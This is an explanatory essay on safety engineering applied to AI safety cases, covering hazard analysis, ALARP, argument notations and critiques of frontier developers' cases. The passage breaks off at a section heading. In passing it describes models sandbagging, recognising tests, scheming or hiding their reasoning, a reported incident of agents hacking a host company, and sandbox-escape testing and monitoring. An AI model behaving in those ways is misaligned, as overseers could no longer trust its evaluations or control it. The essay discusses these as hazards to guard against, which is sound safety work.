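# How Safety Engineers Evaluate Claims That AI Systems Are Safe

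## What a safety claim is and how engineers judge one

AI companies publish documents claiming that their models are safe enough to train, use or sell. Safety engineers work out how a machine could hurt people, make that less likely, and convince sceptical outsiders that the result is good enough. Their field developed earlier, around aircraft, nuclear reactors, railways and chemical plants. Some of them have now applied its methods to the AI companies' claims and found many of the claims inadequate. They call this work assurance, which means establishing justified confidence that a claim about a system is true.

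An engineer cannot check the claim "this model is safe" because it doesn't specify what people will use the model for and where. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) insist that safety is a property of a system in its environment, because the environment is where the harm happens. The US Federal Aviation Administration applies this principle when it certifies airplanes, engines and propellers. It certifies software only as part of a particular function in a particular airplane. AI researchers tend to use "safety" for many kinds of harm, whereas engineers use it only for harm that a system does to its environment and use "security" for harm that the environment does to the system.

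### Hazard, risk and what remains

Suppose a hospital wants to put an AI model in its emergency department. The model reads each arriving patient's symptoms and vital signs and rates how urgently that patient needs a doctor. (The hospital and its numbers are invented.)

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives the standard vocabulary. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as an urgency rating that is too low. A hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, such as when a man having a heart attack gets a low rating and sits in the waiting room. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity, so the hospital can work to reduce either. It can make wrongly low ratings rarer, or it can have staff check waiting patients every ten minutes to catch those who are getting worse.

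Engineers first try to remove a hazard. If they cannot, they reduce the risk. The risk that remains after all mitigations is called the residual risk. A nuclear plant, for example, always carries some chance of a radioactive spill. Someone must knowingly accept this risk, and Feakins and colleagues call that person the risk owner or duty holder. The owner must act if the risk is above a set level, called the risk threshold, and may accept it if it is below. People disagree about who should set the threshold.

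Bloomfield and Rushby describe the traditional process in eight steps. Engineers describe the environment, then what the system should do in it. Next they carry out a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways the system could cause harm. In one such method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they look for unsafe control actions across the whole system, including its people and organisations. They turn the results of the hazard analysis into safety requirements and check that these deal with every hazard. They then specify how the system will work and verify that the finished system meets both the specification and the safety requirements. Finally, they write a case arguing that all these steps were enough.

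According to Bloomfield and Rushby, investigators have traced all accidents of modern aircraft to safety requirements that did not cover the hazards, sometimes because of mistakes in the earlier steps, and none to a failure of verification. They cite the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, a piece of flight-control software whose designers had not dealt with the consequences of a single faulty sensor. An outsider who only checks that a system passes its tests will miss this sort of error.

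### Where safety cases came from

A prescriptive safety law tells firms exactly what to do. For example, after a pump beam broke at Hartley Colliery in 1862 and blocked the mine's only shaft, suffocating 204 miners, Britain required every seam to have at least two shafts or outlets. Inspectors can easily check a rule like that. But lawmakers tend to write such rules after an accident, and they struggle to keep them up to date with new technology. Most British workplace safety law before 1974 was prescriptive, according to the UK Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*.

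Under goal-setting regulation, the regulator states what a firm must achieve, and the firm that creates the risk must show how it achieves it. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 brought this approach to British law without requiring any particular document as proof. The nuclear industry already had such a document, the safety case. The Nuclear Installations Act of 1965 had set up a licensing regime that required safety cases at every phase, and Feakins and colleagues date the safety case's formal introduction to that year.

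The offshore oil industry followed after an explosion and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea production platform, on 6 July 1988 and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry led to the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations of 1992. Cullen described the safety case as "the means by which the operator demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities", so the firm that writes a safety case ought to be its first reader. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) also traces the method to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Flixborough chemical plant explosion of 1974.

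It is harder to say how well safety cases work. Reportable accidents in the UK offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade of the new regime, but other things also changed after Piper Alpha, so we can't tell how much of the fall was due to safety cases. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, concede that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, although most practitioners believe in it. Critics argue that an adequate safety case is very difficult to write and review, and that a poor one gives false assurance.

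### How a case is built

The most widely borrowed definition of a safety case comes from *Safety Case*, an entry in ASEMS, the UK Ministry of Defence's online safety guidance. It defines a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" and show that the system is safe for a specific use in a specific setting.

The Military Aviation Authority reduces this to five questions. What are we looking at? What could go wrong? How bad could it be? What has anyone done, or could anyone do, about it? And what if it happens anyway? The answers have to form a coherent argument, and many real cases fail because they don't. Charles Haddon-Cave, who reviewed the 2006 loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft, complained of "warehouses of inaccessible and impenetrable paper". Paperwork like this may contain plenty of evidence but no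 argument to explain why it matters.

For the triage model, the hospital decides that it can accept one missed emergency in 5,000, and its case might start like this:

- Claim 1: The model is acceptably safe in this hospital's adult emergency department, where a nurse reviews every rating.
  - Argument: The hospital misses an emergency only if the model rates it too low and the nurse lets the rating stand. If both failures are rare enough, Claim 1 holds.
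    - Claim 2: The model rates at most 1 emergency in 500 too low.
      - Evidence: On the records of 10,000 past emergencies, the model rated 10 too low.
    - Claim 3: Nurses correct at least 9 in 10 of the ratings that are too low.
      - Evidence: In a trial, nurses corrected 380 of 400 low ratings that researchers had planted at random.
  - Defeater: The patients who fool the model also fool the nurses.

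The arithmetic looks fine. One in 500 times one in 10 is one in 5,000, and each piece of evidence shows a better result than the claim it supports.

This doubt is a defeater, meaning a specific doubt that would break a step of the argument if it were true. Some heart attacks come without chest pain. If those are the cases the model gets wrong, nurses may get them wrong too, and a trial with randomly planted errors would never reveal it. If nurses catch only half of the model's real mistakes, the hospital misses one emergency in 1,000, five times its limit, even though every piece of evidence in the tree is correct. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise warn against simply assuming that backup components fail independently.

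Their remedy is to make each argument step deductive, so that if the lower claims are true, the upper one must be. The triage argument is deductive only if it adds the claim that nurses correct the model's own errors as often as they correct planted ones. Once that claim is written down, the hospital can test it by showing nurses the ratings that the model actually got wrong. Ten such ratings are too few to measure a rate, so the hospital would have to collect more first. Before a case is finished, its authors must refute every defeater or accept it as residual risk. A reviewer who remains unconvinced can build a counter-case, a structured argument that nobody has shown the system to be safe.

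Engineers commonly use two notations to draw such trees. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) labels the parts just as the triage tree does. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has the same structure but calls a claim a "goal", an argument a "strategy" and an item of evidence a "solution". GSN also has separate symbols for context, such as "this hospital's adult emergency department", and for assumptions, such as the unproved belief that nurses have time to read each rating. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) also includes a way to draw challenges such as the defeater.

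An argument can be unsound in either notation. ASEMS's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* warns that a badly made diagram can give an unrealistic impression of rigour, and that readers find it harder to spot what is missing than to check what is there. For example, the triage tree has no branch for a night when the computer network is down, and nothing in the diagram would prompt a reader to ask for one.

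Bloomfield and Rushby think a finished case should support separate judgements of how safe the system is and how confident anyone can be in that assessment. For example, engineers might judge that a system misses at most one emergency in 5,000 and be 95% confident of that figure, which means they expect to be wrong one time in twenty.

### How safe is "acceptably" safe, and what counts as evidence

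The word "acceptably" in Claim 1 requires a decision about how much risk to accept. British practice bases this decision largely on ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". The duty holder must keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. If a second nurse on each shift would halve the number of missed emergencies, the hospital cannot refuse to add one merely because the cost slightly exceeds the benefit. The Military Aviation Authority requires a risk to be tolerable as well as ALARP, because a risk can still be too high after a firm has done everything practicable to reduce it.

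A safety integrity level is a graded target for how reliable a safety function must be. Engineers set the level by assessing the risk and working out how much of it the function has to remove. Carmakers have their own version in the standard ISO 26262. Feakins and colleagues see a possible counterpart in the levels that AI developers have devised, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. The likeness is loose, since the AI levels rest on voluntary commitments rather than the industry standards that generally underlie integrity levels. The AI levels also start from how dangerous the model has become, whereas an integrity level sets how reliably a safeguard must work.

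Engineers also distinguish between product assurance and process assurance. Product assurance is confidence gained from testing the finished system, while process assurance is confidence gained from how people designed, built and managed it. Both pieces of evidence in the triage tree are product evidence. A record of how the developer chose its training data would be process evidence. ASEMS ranks arguments by merit, with formal proof and repeatable measurement at the top, then statistics, then independent review, and "process followed" and staff competence at the bottom.

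Engineers also need evidence about the process used to develop a system. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that test flights are only part of the argument. Process probably matters more for AI than for most products, because the product evidence is weaker. Engineers understand little of the detail of how a large model works inside, so they have to test it from the outside, and Bloomfield and Rushby think such tests give very low confidence.

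### What AI developers publish

The disputed documents mostly concern frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the most capable level available. They come in a few types.

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model, covering the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. A safety framework is a company-wide policy that lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, sets a threshold for each, and specifies the safeguards the company must have in place once a model crosses it. According to Buhl and colleagues, four of the sixteen companies that had promised to publish frameworks before a 2025 international AI summit had done so by October 2024. Some developers also publish risk reports, in which they assess how much danger their models pose with current safeguards in place.

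A few developers have also written safety cases. A safety case covers one system and is harder to make than a framework, because a company can show that it followed its own framework fully without showing that the system is safe. Buhl and colleagues say that a safety case must also justify the framework by explaining why the threshold is where it is and why a model below it is safe enough to release. They add that the case has to be about outcomes, since "We tested the model with the best available techniques" may be true of a dangerous model. Safety engineers disagree to some extent about whether the AI industry's safety cases qualify as safety cases.

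### The arguments developers use

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments that an AI system is safe into types. It focuses on catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, rather than the everyday harms of a triage model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has since built on this scheme.

An inability argument is the claim that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm in any realistic setting. A red team, a group of people who play the attacker, works out how the model or its users might cause a catastrophe. The team then designs tasks that anyone following those plans would have to be able to do, and testers train the model specifically on those tasks. If the model still fails, they conclude that it could not carry out the plans either. Tests of whether a model can do something dangerous are called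 capability evaluations, and the argument is only as good as these tests. It is weaker if the red team overlooks a plan, if the model performs below its real ability (sandbagging), or if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently (evaluation awareness).

In a control argument, developers grant that the model might be capable of the harm and rely on safeguards around it, such as monitoring or restricted internet access. The nurse in the triage case is one such safeguard. Clymer and colleagues want developers to assume that some models and users will try the best strategy they have for causing harm. The red team then acts as the attackers and tries to defeat the safeguards.

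In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the model could do the harm but claims that it reliably won't. The evidence has to show much more in this case, because good behaviour under test must carry over to real use. Real use differs from testing, a problem known as distribution shift, if only because millions of users will put more effort into misusing a model than any test team can. Some inputs that cause terrible behaviour may also be so rare that testers never find them. Clymer and colleagues judged in 2024 that the two most important ways of addressing these problems would probably need fundamental research advances.

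They list deference as another type of argument, in which people rely on the judgment of AI advisers that have earned trust. They expected developers to rely first on inability, then control, then trustworthiness and finally deference as models grew more powerful. On that view, developers need stronger evidence as their systems become harder to understand.

### Who the critics are

The safety engineers in these disputes are people who made their careers assuring safety-critical systems. Bloomfield and Rushby were among the first to propose structured safety cases, and they describe themselves as outsiders to AI who neither research nor develop it. Habli and Feakins work on safe autonomous systems at the University of York, and their co-author Morgan is from the university's law school.

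Other well-known critics of the same documents come mostly from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Feakins and colleagues report that one of them, Greenblatt, thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence and that writing safety cases has bad "epistemic effects". They have some sympathy with him, since engineers have long had similar worries about safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision. Bowen and colleagues read a 1997 Ministry of Defence standard as allowing testing to stop once a developer has one compelling case. Feakins and colleagues call that reading questionable, because the ministry expects safety work on a system to continue until it is scrapped.

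## How AI developers' safety cases differ from those of other industries

In 2024, AI researchers borrowed the safety case from industries that had used it for decades. Feakins and colleagues compared their version, which they call the "alignment safety case", with the original. They concluded that AI researchers had kept the name and the basic idea but left out much of the engineering work that a safety case is meant to record.

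Feakins and colleagues mostly criticise proposals rather than finished safety cases for real models. The March 2026 preprint of their paper lists thirteen documents. Eleven are research papers and sketches from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, Apollo Research (which tests AI models for deception) and others. The other two are Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks. None of the research had been formally peer reviewed, which Feakins and colleagues attribute to how fast the field works.

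### The argument from a borrowed record

Clymer and colleagues recommend safety cases to AI developers partly because six British industries use them. Buhl and colleagues likewise cite nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles. The York researchers lay this reasoning out in steps:

1. Engineers have used safety cases in safety-critical industries.
2. Those industries offer techniques that carry over to frontier AI.
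3. Developers should therefore use safety cases for frontier AI.

They add that Step 2 only helps if developers actually carry the techniques over. Otherwise, aviation's record is not evidence about the developers' documents. The York complaint is like objecting to a drug company that runs a "clinical trial" with no control group and then cites the good record of clinical trials in general.

The logic is fine, but it removes only one of the reasons for writing safety cases. A developer could say that a structured argument is useful because it makes people write down their assumptions, whatever happened in the nuclear industry. Feakins and colleagues answer that the developer should then call the document something else.

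The condition is also easy to meet as they word it, since developers fail it only by transferring *no* relevant technique. Feakins and colleagues concede that every document they surveyed draws on safety engineering in some way, and many use its notations. The disagreement is therefore about which parts of the method matter, and neither side has much evidence. Buhl and colleagues admit that little research shows safety cases work at all, and nobody in this debate has shown which parts make them effective. The York researchers base their view of what is essential on decades of professional practice, but they have no experiment to support it, so each of their specific criticisms has to be judged separately.

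### Where the case begins

Feakins and colleagues mainly criticize AI researchers for starting the safety case only when the model is finished. In other industries, engineers start a safety case when development starts and keep it up to date until the system is scrapped. Clymer and colleagues, by contrast, write that they "specifically focus on deployment decisions", and their case covers a limited "deployment window". Feakins and colleagues think that developers who take this approach end up arguing that a model is safe because they tested it and found nothing wrong, whereas a case for an aircraft also covers how engineers designed it.

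Decisions made early in development can ruin later safeguards. Many developers plan to monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes out before it answers. If a developer adopts a new architecture that performs better but reasons in a form people can't read, this monitoring won't work. The safety team might not discover the problem until months later, when it writes its case for release. Feakins and colleagues want managers to consider such effects on safeguards before the new architecture is built. They also want the safety case to record choices such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data.

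The charge fits Clymer and colleagues, who say only that others could adapt their framework to decisions about training, but it fits some of the others less well. Buhl and colleagues apply safety cases to decisions to develop a system, which includes designing, training and fine-tuning it, as well as to decisions to deploy it. The possible safety cases in Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) would ideally bound the probability of catastrophe "from training or deploying an AI system". *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (2025), by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, discusses steps that developers can take during development and the risk assessment that should underlie a case.

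Feakins and colleagues know about these passages and find them too brief. They also object that Hilton and colleagues divide the work into separate cases, such as a "pretraining safety case", when the stages of development affect one another. With the unreadable architecture, for example, each stage might pass its own review while the combination fails. Finally, Hilton and colleagues imply that arguments about a developer's culture matter only for systems of low capability. Feakins and colleagues think these arguments matter more for powerful systems, because people who can't see inside such a system depend more on the organisation that runs it. Both groups may be partly right, since a good culture can't prove that a very capable model is harmless, but a bad one could undermine any other proof.

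An AI researcher might also reply that starting from measured behaviour is starting from the best evidence, because the Ministry of Defence's own guidance ranks "process followed" near the bottom of its list of arguments, below measurement. The York researchers don't address this reply, which would be a good one if the tests were good. But tests of frontier models are weak, and developers can measure the effects of some design decisions too. For example, a developer who filters the training data can train one model with the filter and one without, then compare their answers. The criticism still holds, but as a complaint about emphasis, since the literature mentions development and then does little with it.

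In the October 2026 post *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, the AI Security Institute warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage them.

### Evidence without an argument

In Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation, an argument is supposed to explain why the evidence supports the claim. Feakins and colleagues found that this argument is missing at one point in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans and colleagues, 2024), which shows how a developer might argue that a model can't carry out dangerous hacking. The template puts evidence directly beneath the claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument between them.

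Suppose a developer claims that a model poses "no risk" of novel attacks because it failed forty hacking tasks. The claim follows only if the tasks cover the attacks that matter, any attacker capable of a novel attack would have passed them, and the model performed as well as it could. Any of these assumptions could be false, but if the developer leaves out the argument, nothing prompts the reader to question them. An engineer would probably also object to the words "no risk", since some risk nearly always remains.

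But this is one claim in one template, and most of that template consists of the kind of step-by-step breakdown that the York researchers want. Their own example, described below, also attaches evidence directly to its lowest goals, which Goal Structuring Notation, the notation they use, allows. Reviewers need the reasoning written down so that they can challenge it. Following the notation doesn't guarantee this, because a box marked "argument" can contain a sentence too vague to be useful.

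### Risk cases, hard standards and security

Clymer and colleagues briefly suggest that reviewers consider a "risk case" alongside each safety case. The risk case would argue that the system is dangerous, so that reviewers hear from more than the side that wants approval. The International AI Safety Report, a government-backed research review, repeated the recommendation. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence and other authorities had already considered and rejected risk cases. They also object that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, as the Nimrod inquiry had proposed, not accompany them.

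This is the weakest of these criticisms. If the ministry turned down risk cases as a replacement, its decision has little bearing on using them as a supplement. The idea also looks a lot like the counter-case, which safety engineers themselves use to challenge a safety case. Clymer and colleagues do seem to have adopted the term without its history, and a reader who looks it up will find a different proposal, which is a reason to change the name.

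The York researchers also criticise Clymer and colleagues for wanting to "concretise" safety cases into hard standards. They think this would undo the flexibility of goal-setting regulation. If a regulator turns one successful case into a general rule, the next firm can follow it without thinking about its own system. The danger is real, but other industries do combine safety cases with standards. Carmakers, for example, write safety cases and also follow ISO 26262, and Feakins and colleagues want equivalent standards for AI. They would need to distinguish standards that help a developer argue that its system is safe from those that let it skip the argument.

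Safety engineers will probably be surprised by the idea of a "national security safety case", which appears in a 2025 paper from Apollo Research, because they have usually kept safety and security cases separate. This is harder to do with AI. If a terrorist tricks a model into helping with a weapon, the security failure and the harm to the public are part of the same chain of events, and a case that covered only one of them would be of little use.

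### Which harms count

Clymer and colleagues restrict their framework to catastrophes. Safety engineers usually consider a wider range of physical and environmental harms, and increasingly some psychological harms. Feakins and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. It could hurt many people without meeting the definition of a catastrophe.

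Feakins and colleagues sharpen this objection in their preprint with the example of goal misspecification, a well-known hazard in which developers mistakenly give a model the wrong goal. They ask whether this counts as a hazardous event only once the damage reaches billions of dollars, or only if the model is also superintelligent and scheming, and who decides. Engineers ordinarily identify a hazard first and then work out how severe its consequences could be. If severity determines which hazards are listed, engineers have to know the severity before doing the analysis meant to establish it.

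AI researchers can reasonably reply that every safety case has a scope. A case about engineered diseases needn't cover bad medical advice, as long as nobody takes it to show that the model is safe in general. Buhl and colleagues also take a broader view of hazards than Clymer and colleagues. The York researchers' own worked example has "catastrophic impact" in its top goal, so they evidently accept that a case may focus on the worst outcomes. But they are still right that a developer who wants to find the route to a catastrophe should start with hazards that look minor.

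Engineers often estimate a risk by multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity, but this method also has trouble with extreme harms. If human extinction counts as infinitely bad, any probability above zero gives an infinite risk, so a one-in-a-billion chance rates the same as a one-in-ten chance. Feakins and colleagues suggest in the preprint that the ALARP principle eases this difficulty, because a risk owner may go ahead once the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

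Under the ALARP principle ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a system's owner must keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If a catastrophe's severity is infinite, the owner can never reach that point and go ahead, because even cutting the probability from two in a billion to one in a billion would be worth an infinite amount. ALARP therefore works only after somebody has put a finite value on the catastrophe. The alternative is to set a limit on its probability directly.

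### From hazards to requirements

A hazard log is a running record of a system's hazards. Engineers use it to track which ones they still have to address, and they may link it to a tracking system that assigns the work to particular people. In the invented hospital from the previous section, the log would have an entry for urgency ratings that are too low and another for nights when the network is down. If the second entry listed no action, someone would have to explain why before the system went live.

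AI developers rarely keep hazard logs, but Feakins and colleagues describe the field as "already well-placed" to do so, since developers already run evaluations, write about their safety concerns and publish system cards. The missing step is mostly clerical. Developers would need to link each known hazard to an action and an owner, and maintain the record from one model to the next.

Derived safety requirements are much harder. A derived requirement is a specific demand on part of a system, worked out from a hazard or a general obligation. For example, the hospital derived its separate limits for the model and the nurses from its overall limit on missed emergencies. Engineers use numbers like these to decide what to build, and testers use them to decide when it fails.

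In other industries, Feakins and colleagues note, engineers derive requirements from obligations in established regulations and standards. Frontier AI has no equivalent yet, a gap across the whole field that they describe but don't fill. Nobody knows how to calculate requirements for a frontier model from an acceptable level of risk. Suppose a government decided how small the chance of an AI-assisted biological attack must be. To turn that into a refusal rate or a limit on the model's knowledge, a developer would need to know how many people would attempt an attack, how much the model would help them, and how often they would get past the safeguards.

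Some people are starting to work towards standards for AI. AISI hopes that best practice agreed with developers could later inform formal technical standards, though it is not seeking to impose requirements. The blogger Zvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027.

### OpenAI moves the case to training

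OpenAI has now accepted part of the York argument, whether or not it had the York paper in mind. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, the company states that structured safety documentation, ideally amounting to a safety case, should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the aim is to prevent incidents like the one in July, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

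The technical guidelines start with alignment. Developers should check training data with AI agents and by hand, and make sure the model isn't rewarded for cheating on its tasks. They should track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further progress. The automated graders that score its work shouldn't see its chain of thought, because a model trained on those scores might learn to hide its reasoning.

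The next step is containment. Developers should use partly trained versions of the model to attack the sandbox, the closed environment in which it trains, then repair any gaps found. They should keep tamper-proof records of what the agents did. A live monitoring system should alert an on-call person to dangerous behaviour and be able to pause the run automatically.

*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the management side of OpenAI's proposed safety principles for frontier AI training. The reviewers of a safety case include the head of the research team or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each reviewer can veto the run. Managers responsible for a run are accountable for its safety case and for any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses.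 Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output, for example to train or grade another model, so that they can undo the effects.

A York engineer would recognise much in the guidelines, which name the people responsible, treat organisation as part of safety and apply before the model is finished. But reinforcement learning comes after a developer has chosen the architecture and the pre-training data, so some of the decisions that Feakins and colleagues care about most have already been made. The guidelines also leave out deployment. A training case alone would split the argument in the way that the York researchers criticised in Hilton and colleagues.

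OpenAI's approach has since expanded to cover much more of a model's life. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from November, OpenAI reports that it has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to use by the company's own staff, and another before release to outsiders. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the system that contains them. It relies mainly on containment and monitoring during training, then more on alignment and other controls as a model gains access to the world. This approach would meet the York standard if one argument connected the stages, so that a reviewer deciding on release could see which early assumptions had failed.

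OpenAI describes the full safety case as an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that AI cases are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Feakins and colleagues also expect many of safety engineering's quantitative methods to work poorly for AI, and they point out that engineers already doubted whether formal proof was practical for much simpler software. But they think developers should still follow the field's other practices, such as looking for hazards early and recording who accepted which risk.

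Zvi, a commentator rather than a safety engineer, praises the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He reasonably worries about approaches that work by listing risks, since a list can't include a failure that nobody thought of. He would also count it as an incident when a model tries to misbehave and a safeguard stops it, as aviation has long done with near misses.

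### Greenblatt's doubt

The York researchers want fuller safety cases, but Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has two separate reasons for thinking AI companies should put their effort elsewhere.

In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025), Greenblatt doubts that companies will manage to make such cases if very powerful AI arrives within a few years. A high-assurance case would have to show, in a way that outsiders can check, that the risk of an existential catastrophe is very low.

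His other reason is that the format harms people's reasoning. He prefers risk reports, the approach recommended in a later post, *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025). The writer of a safety case knows from the start what the conclusion has to be. If the evidence is poor, the company must either hold back its product or stretch the argument, and its staff will be tempted to do the latter. A risk report can end with any conclusion, including "the danger is high and we are going ahead anyway". Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has long made a similar complaint about safety cases in other industries.

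Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt has described rubber-stamping, or "paper safety", which engineers already worry about. They say that in a proper safety case, people collect evidence about risk throughout development, as Greenblatt wants developers to do. They think he is attacking the alignment field's version of a safety case, which comes at the end of development, when the company already wants to release the system.

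Starting a safety case early reduces the pressure to declare a system safe, because hazards are easier to fix before anyone has announced a launch date. It does not guarantee a sound case, even when engineers follow the full method. The Nimrod safety case came from British defence, where safety cases are supposed to run through a system's whole life, and it still turned into paper safety. According to Zvi's outline, OpenAI's guidelines include a partial remedy in the form of written "pre-mortems", where dissenters imagine that a run has gone badly and explain why.

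Feakins and colleagues offer no answer to Greenblatt's prediction, which events so far tend to support. OpenAI now uses the term "safety case" for an internal process, but describes the rigour of aviation as something to work towards. A risk report and a good safety case would share most of their evidence. The main difference is that a safety case must conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable. A regulator deciding whether to approve a system needs someone to make and defend that claim, while a public that mainly wants to know how serious the risks are may learn more from a risk report.

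### What York researchers would build

York's engineers have been developing their own methods for AI since before the current debate. Hawkins and colleagues published the one called AMLAS in 2021, in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*. It covers a single machine-learning component inside a larger system, and it has six stages, each of which adds a piece to the safety argument. For the hospital's triage model they would go roughly like this:

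1. **Scope.** Engineers describe the emergency department and decide what the model must do to keep the whole system safe.
2. **Requirements.** They turn this into demands that a machine-learning team can test, such as "rate at most 1 emergency in 500 too low, even when a blood-pressure reading is missing".
3. **Data.** They show that the patient records are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. If few of the records come from people whose heart attacks caused no chest pain, the hospital needs more of them.
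4. **Learning.** The developers justify their choice of model and how they trained it.
5. **Verification.** Testers check the model against the requirements, using records that the developers never saw.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model and show that it still meets the requirements in the real department, with its real nurses and equipment.

Before anyone trained the model, the third stage would have a good chance of exposing the doubt that undermined the hospital's case in the previous section. The doubt was that nurses might misjudge the same patients as the model.

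AMLAS suits a component with one function. If a hospital buys access to a frontier model, neither the hospital nor the developer has enough information to write the whole safety argument. The hospital can't complete the data stage because it didn't choose the training data and can't inspect it, and the developer can't complete the scoping stage because it doesn't know about the hospital.

Habli and colleagues try to cover such systems in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case weighs safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case joins the social, ethical and technical parts in one argument that a reviewer can trace. A grounded case follows established safety practice, such as paying attention to context and making the effort proportionate to the risk. AMLAS supplies the argument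 about the machine-learning component, and other arguments cover the complete system and its ethics.

If the hospital's model met the overall limit on missed emergencies but missed women's heart attacks three times as often as men's, it would still pass under an argument about the average. Under the BIG approach, the hospital would have to ask who gains from faster triage and who bears the remaining risk, and then justify the answer or fix the model. The part of the case about the complete system would cover the nurses and the network failure. If the model were general-purpose, the hospital would also need an argument about hazardous behaviour that comes with the model's wider abilities, such as offering a treatment plan that nobody asked for.

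There is less experience with arguments about frontier models than with the other parts of a safety case. Habli and colleagues explain how such an argument would fit into the overall case and illustrate their approach with examples, but an example is much easier to complete than a safety case for a model that millions of people use in ways its developer never planned.

Feakins and colleagues come closest to frontier AI with an example of their own in Goal Structuring Notation. It deals with two hazardous events. One is a model giving out material relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its developers want during training while really pursuing something else. One branch on CBRN runs as follows, slightly reworded:

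- Goal: The frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in its operational context.
  - Strategy: Argue over each hazardous event that the developer has identified.
    - Goal: The controls on hazardous CBRN output are sufficient.
      - Strategy: Argue over controls throughout the system's life.
        - Goal: The controls during development are sufficient.
          - Goal: Steps taken before pre-training limit the model's ability to output CBRN-relevant content.
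            - Solution: The developer filtered CBRN information out of the training data, and harmful CBRN outputs fell by X% compared with earlier models.

Other branches cover deployment and the period after it, using evidence such as how many hours testers needed to bypass the safeguards and how well monitoring catches dangerous answers. The example shows what the York researchers mean by a case that runs through a system's life. A reviewer who reads the case learns what the developer did before training began, which final tests would not show.

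The original has "X" in place of a figure. Suppose a developer fills in 90%, so that a test which used to produce 1,000 harmful answers now produces 100. The branch can't show whether that is sufficient, because nobody has derived a requirement for how few is few enough. Comparing with earlier models adds another problem, since a more capable model could give fewer harmful answers but make each of them more useful to an attacker. The argument also has defeaters, since a model with web access could look up whatever the filter removed, and a strong one might work some of it out from ordinary chemistry. The later controls are there partly to catch such failures, but each of them also has an X to be filled in.

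The deceptive alignment branches are weaker still. Feakins and colleagues offer a choice between two published definitions of the hazard, so the developer would have to choose one before it could claim to have controlled the hazard. For evidence, they rely partly on training methods that reduce deception, citing work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that the developer might accept the rest as residual risk. But that rate was measured in tests, so it would also fall if the model had only become better at recognising tests and still schemed as often outside them.

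Feakins and colleagues present all this as an illustration to build on in later work. They haven't filled it in for an actual model or compared it with the kind of case they criticise. Researchers could run that comparison with fairly modest resources. They could give two groups of reviewers the same model with the same hidden flaws, provide one group with a York-style case and the other with a case that starts at deployment, and count the flaws each group finds.

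## Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Nobody has settled what figures would make a case like the York researchers' example good enough. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025), a paper mostly about military AI from the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, treats this as the central gap in AI safety work. Khlaaf and West argue that no society has yet decided how much harm from AI it will accept, so developers have set their own thresholds. They also accuse developers of redefining safety engineering terms in ways that let weaker evidence pass.

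A risk threshold depends on risk tolerance, the amount of risk that a society or a person will put up with. Engineers can estimate that a dam has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given year, but they cannot calculate whether the people in the valley below ought to accept that risk.

### Starr's two ways of counting harm

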